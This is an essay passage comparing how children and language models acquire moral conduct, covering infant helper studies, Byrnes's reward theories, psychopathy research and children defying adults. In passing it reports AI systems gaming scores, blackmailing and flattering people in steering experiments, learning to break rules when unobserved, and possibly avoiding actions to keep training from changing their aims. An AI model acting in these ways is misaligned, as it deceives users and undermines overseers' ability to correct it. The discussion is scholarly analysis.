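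Training a model on only as many words as a child hears removes just part of the difference between the two learners. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) points out that developers often run such a model through its text up to ten times, whereas an infant hears everything once. In *Baby Scale* (2026), researchers trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, these models improved acceptably on tests of grammar, but on tests of meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on artificial text. Moral rules are about the world, so a model trained on so few words might fail to learn them simply because it knows too little about what people do.

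*Baby Scale* also offers some support to the defenders. The words its models predicted more easily tended to be the ones children learned, so something about what adults say to children may affect both learners despite their other differences.

### Correction before language

The order of learning matters more to the most striking result than the amount does. Developers correct a model after it has been trained on text depicting many honest people and many crooks. On the persona account, the correction then selects one of these characters.

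A baby has been fed and comforted, and perhaps bitten by her brother, before she knows the words for these things. If her father says "no" when she pulls the cat's tail, she can't be choosing among characters she knows from books. Adults' responses still seem to matter at this age. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* links caregivers' encouragement and praise early in the second year to toddlers' helping at the time and later.

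The order of learning therefore means that the main explanation of emergent misalignment can't apply to a one-year-old. This objection is weaker for a seven-year-old, who has had years of bedtime stories and has probably heard someone called a liar. It hardly affects the finding that an explanation can determine which rule a learner takes from ambiguous examples, provided the child is old enough to understand the explanation.

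### What do babies start with?

A child may also begin with moral leanings that a model has to get from text. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The researchers then offered the babies both characters, and all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also tended to prefer the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

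*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation. The climber had bounced up and down after reaching the top, and babies may have liked whichever character was paired with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the bouncing against a social cue, the climber's gaze, and concluded that the gaze mattered instead. Babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top, which showed where it wanted to go.

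Independent attempts to replicate the result have mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. Dozens of laboratories then tested hundreds of babies with the same hill scene for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, and about half of the babies reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

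Hamlin and her colleagues still defend the finding that infants prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that finds an overall preference across various scenes, even including the studies that failed to find one. In the paper's first experiment, run by video call, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a dropped ball than at one that always took it away.

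The babies did much worse when one of a puppet's five acts was out of character. Only one of the planned analyses showed a preference for the kinder puppet when the odd act came last, and none did when it came first. For the comparison with models, I would give this more weight than the dispute about the hill, because hardly anyone a baby meets is consistent. If babies can't form an opinion of a puppet that is kind four times out of five, they are unlikely to be working out anyone's character, including their own, from a mixture of good and bad acts.

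Researchers study newborns to find preferences that experience can't explain. Geraci, Surian and colleagues, in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies two films side by side. In one, a ball helped another up a slope, and in the other, a ball pushed another down. Fourteen of 18 babies looked longer at the helping film, for an average of 46 seconds against 30, and so did 14 of 18 in a second group. Babies showed no such preference when the ball being pushed was plainly an object.

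These groups are small, and babies can look at something without approving of it. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that babies treat helping as a sign of who cares for whom, which is useful for them to know because they depend on others for food.

It is therefore doubtful that infants are born preferring good characters, but much less doubtful that they are born with an interest in people. Geraci and colleagues cite evidence that newborns look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, and that they get more upset when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear a recording of their own cry. If a model learned moral distinctions without this inborn interest, that would show only that such learning is possible without it.

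### Why kindness might last when nobody is watching

An interest in faces is not enough to explain a conscience. Steve Byrnes's theory of the brain's steering subsystem is partly meant to explain how one could lead to the other. The subsystem's fixed circuits can detect a face or a voice, but they don't represent the concept of a friend, let alone of a lie. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict from a person's thoughts what the fixed circuits are about to do.

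In his essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone uses laughter as an example of this. A baby laughs when tickled because her fixed circuits detect a little danger in a safe setting. As she grows, a Thought Assessor learns to recognize the same mixture in more complicated situations, until a joke can make her laugh. Similarly, a child who has often felt bad beside a crying friend could come to feel bad just thinking of one.

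Marblestone's best evidence that brains can do something like this comes from songbirds. A young bird remembers an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Certain neurons signal reward when a note comes closer to the remembered one, even though nobody praises the bird. So a brain can reward itself by comparing what it has just done with a standard it learned earlier. The songbird evidence doesn't show whether human compassion works this way.

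In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes asks why people don't unlearn compassion when no one is around. He imagines being offered a button that would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth. Nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AI system whose reward depends only on what its trainers can see has no such deterrent. When it breaks a rule and they miss it, it is rewarded and learns to break rules when they won't notice.

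Byrnes suggests that the brain's detector of other people learns only while people are present, and otherwise applies what it has learned without revising it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had to build this pause in learning into their simulated learner, so Byrnes's theory, if true, would explain where a child gets it. *Reward Function Design* adds a second inborn source of good conduct, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward. A girl can feel a little of her friends' approval at any time by imagining how they would react if they could see her. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day.

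Suppose, using invented numbers, that not brushing her teeth gives the girl a reward of 2, and that the pang she feels when her mother believes her lie subtracts 3. Getting away with the lie then makes her less likely to repeat it, whereas a model that cheats undetected keeps its whole score. If an inborn reward of this kind exists, we can't use models rewarded for cheating to infer what happens to children whose lies go unnoticed.

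The pang may eventually stop deterring her from lying. If it faded from 3 to 1, much as the amygdala's response to lying faded in Garrett and colleagues' study, the lie would leave her better off overall.

### Sympathy, guilt and attachment

The psychologist James Blair made the best-known case that moral learning depends on feeling. In his theory, the sight of someone's distress normally stops an attacker, much as a losing dog's submission stops a fight. Children who have felt this inhibition often enough come to dislike the thought of causing distress. Blair proposed that psychopaths, who show little guilt or empathy, lack this mechanism.

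In 1995, Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals whether acts such as hitting someone and talking in class would still be wrong if no rule forbade them. The other patients distinguished the two kinds of act, but the psychopaths didn't. Oddly, the psychopaths said that all the acts would still be wrong, which Blair thought might be an attempt to appear reformed. They also seldom mentioned the victims' welfare. In a later study, psychopaths showed weaker skin responses than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress.

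In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 offenders a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them, so the offenders had no reason to condemn everything. Those with higher overall scores for psychopathy were no worse at identifying the wrong acts, although those who scored high on coldness of feeling did somewhat worse. Psychopaths also tend to be impulsive, so even a clear failure to tell right from wrong wouldn't prove that a lack of sympathy had caused it.

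The later result suggests that a person can know that hitting is wrong without being much troubled by it. If so, a learner that lacks sympathy might still provide reasonable evidence about how people learn moral judgement, but it would provide poor evidence about how they come to care, or why they hold back from doing wrong when they could get away with it.

Attachment also complicates the comparison, because it may matter more for some children than for others. Grazyna Kochanska followed toddlers as they grew and measured signs of conscience, such as keeping a rule when alone. Among fearful toddlers, those whose mothers disciplined gently tended to develop a stronger conscience. Among fearless toddlers, gentle discipline had little relation to conscience, and a secure attachment to the mother was the better predictor. Kochanska couldn't assign children to mothers, so these are only correlations.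 But if two children in one family can learn the same conduct in different ways, a pattern found in one kind of language model is unlikely to describe both.

Models may have internal states that play some of the role feelings play in people. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representations of emotions. This changed how often the model blackmailed people, flattered them or gamed its score. Zare accepts that these states affect what the model does, but argues that character requires three more things.

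Language models lack three things that people bring to moral learning. The first is a stake in what happens. A robot can't ignore its own flat battery, but a language model can ignore a sentence about one. The second is a continuous history, in which the learner remembers events as things it did or went through and is changed by them. The third is a lasting sense of self that connects this history to the learner's values. Zare compares gratitude with shame. A model can produce a grateful reply from what is in the conversation, but shame requires a past of one's own and a reputation to lose, as when a mother catches her daughter lying.

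A system without this kind of continuity can still become corrupt through what it has undergone, though Zare suggests otherwise. Betley and colleagues' model became worse through training and stayed worse. But it had no memory of having written insecure code and nothing to regret. What a child does after a lie often depends on memory and regret. She may confess, avoid her mother for an hour, or decide that it wasn't really a lie. The argument about character therefore doesn't undermine the finding that bad conduct spreads in models, but it removes most of the reason to expect that a child would follow the same path after lying.

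### Children who argue back

Fine-tuning treats the developer's examples as right, but children don't assume that adults are right. In 1980, Donna Weston and Elliot Turiel told children aged 5 to 11 about schools with unusual rules. Most accepted that a school could let children take their clothes off, but not hit each other. They judged the school's rule by its effect on the children, which a learner that only absorbed rules could not do.

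Critics have found the line between morality and convention less sharp than Turiel's theory implies. In a 1993 study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, many adults in Brazil and the United States said that disgusting but harmless acts were wrong everywhere. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues reported in 2007 that adults were readier to excuse a captain for whipping a sailor if it happened centuries ago, when whipping was normal practice. Neither finding gives much reason to discount a six-year-old's refusal to accept that a school can permit hitting.

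Assistants also refuse instructions, but a model that refuses to help with a burglary is usually doing what its developers trained it to do. A boy who refuses when his father tells him to hit his cousin back is defying the person who is raising him.

Children also partly choose what they learn from. They choose friends, avoid bullies and get their parents to explain things. Byrnes gives the example of an adult who never tries a cigarette to avoid becoming addicted, and a twelve-year-old might keep away from friends who shoplift for a similar reason. A model has no choice about which examples its developers use for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning it does produce the replies that are scored, and some researchers worry that a capable model could avoid certain actions so that training never changes its aims. That would be a closer parallel to the twelve-year-old's choice.

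All this makes it risky to predict how a parent's lesson will affect a child from how a training set affects a model. The same hundred examples of dishonesty might make one child dishonest and another determined to be honest. This problem doesn't weaken experiments that test only what a learner could infer from given evidence.

### Brought up for whose good?

Thomas, Steele and colleagues distinguish caring for someone from other relationships in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (2025). Friends expect favours in return. In dominance relationships, the stronger party's goals come first. A carer is also the stronger party, but she uses her strength for what she believes is the other's good, often to help the other manage without her. Gopnik, a co-author, makes the same point when she describes parents as raising people who can reject their values.

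Thomas and colleagues argue that babies understand some of this before they can talk. They cite evidence that infants expect a large character to respond to a small one's distress when the two are close, but don't expect the small one to respond to the large one's. Alternatively, babies may have learned only that screaming is followed by a face and then by relief. If Thomas and colleagues are right, a toddler could take her mother's "no" as coming from someone on her side, which might affect what she learns from it. The evidence so far concerns what babies expect of characters on a screen, so any effect on moral learning is a guess.

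Developers mostly train an assistant for the good of its users and the company, so they call a model misaligned when it departs from the conduct they intended. But if a girl grows up to reject her parents' contempt for the neighbours, her upbringing has in one way gone well. A study that looked for emergent misalignment in children by counting departures from their parents' values would therefore measure the wrong thing. It could count harm to other people instead.

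### Testing whether a difference matters

Defenders of the comparison can sometimes test whether a difference matters by changing the model, as Askin and colleagues did with their artificial language. When Frank trained models on the kind of speech children hear, they still didn't learn like children, so the kind of text doesn't explain the gap he found.

This method can miss differences that matter only in combination. A model might behave much the same when given either a simulated pang of guilt or a lasting memory, but quite differently when given both, since guilt has little effect on a learner that forgets what it did. Researchers can't test every combination, and some differences, such as having a mother, are hard to simulate at all. It seems fair to ask anyone who applies a result to children to address at least the differences that bear directly on it.

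| Difference | Finding it affects most | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of language | How many bad examples it takes for misconduct to spread | Rules out comparing numbers, but not the possibility of spread |
| Reading before correction | Emergent misalignment as the choice of a known character | Very serious for toddlers, less so for a seven-year-old |
| Inborn social drives | Rewarded cheating that leads to worse conduct | Serious if Byrnes is right, which nobody has established |
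| Sympathy, guilt and attachment | Anything about caring, or about what follows a lie | Serious for caring and conduct, slight for judgement |
| Children's resistance to adults | The effect of a set of examples on later conduct | Moderate, and greater in older children |
| Carers' aims | What counts as a lesson gone wrong | Avoidable, if researchers measure harm instead of disobedience |
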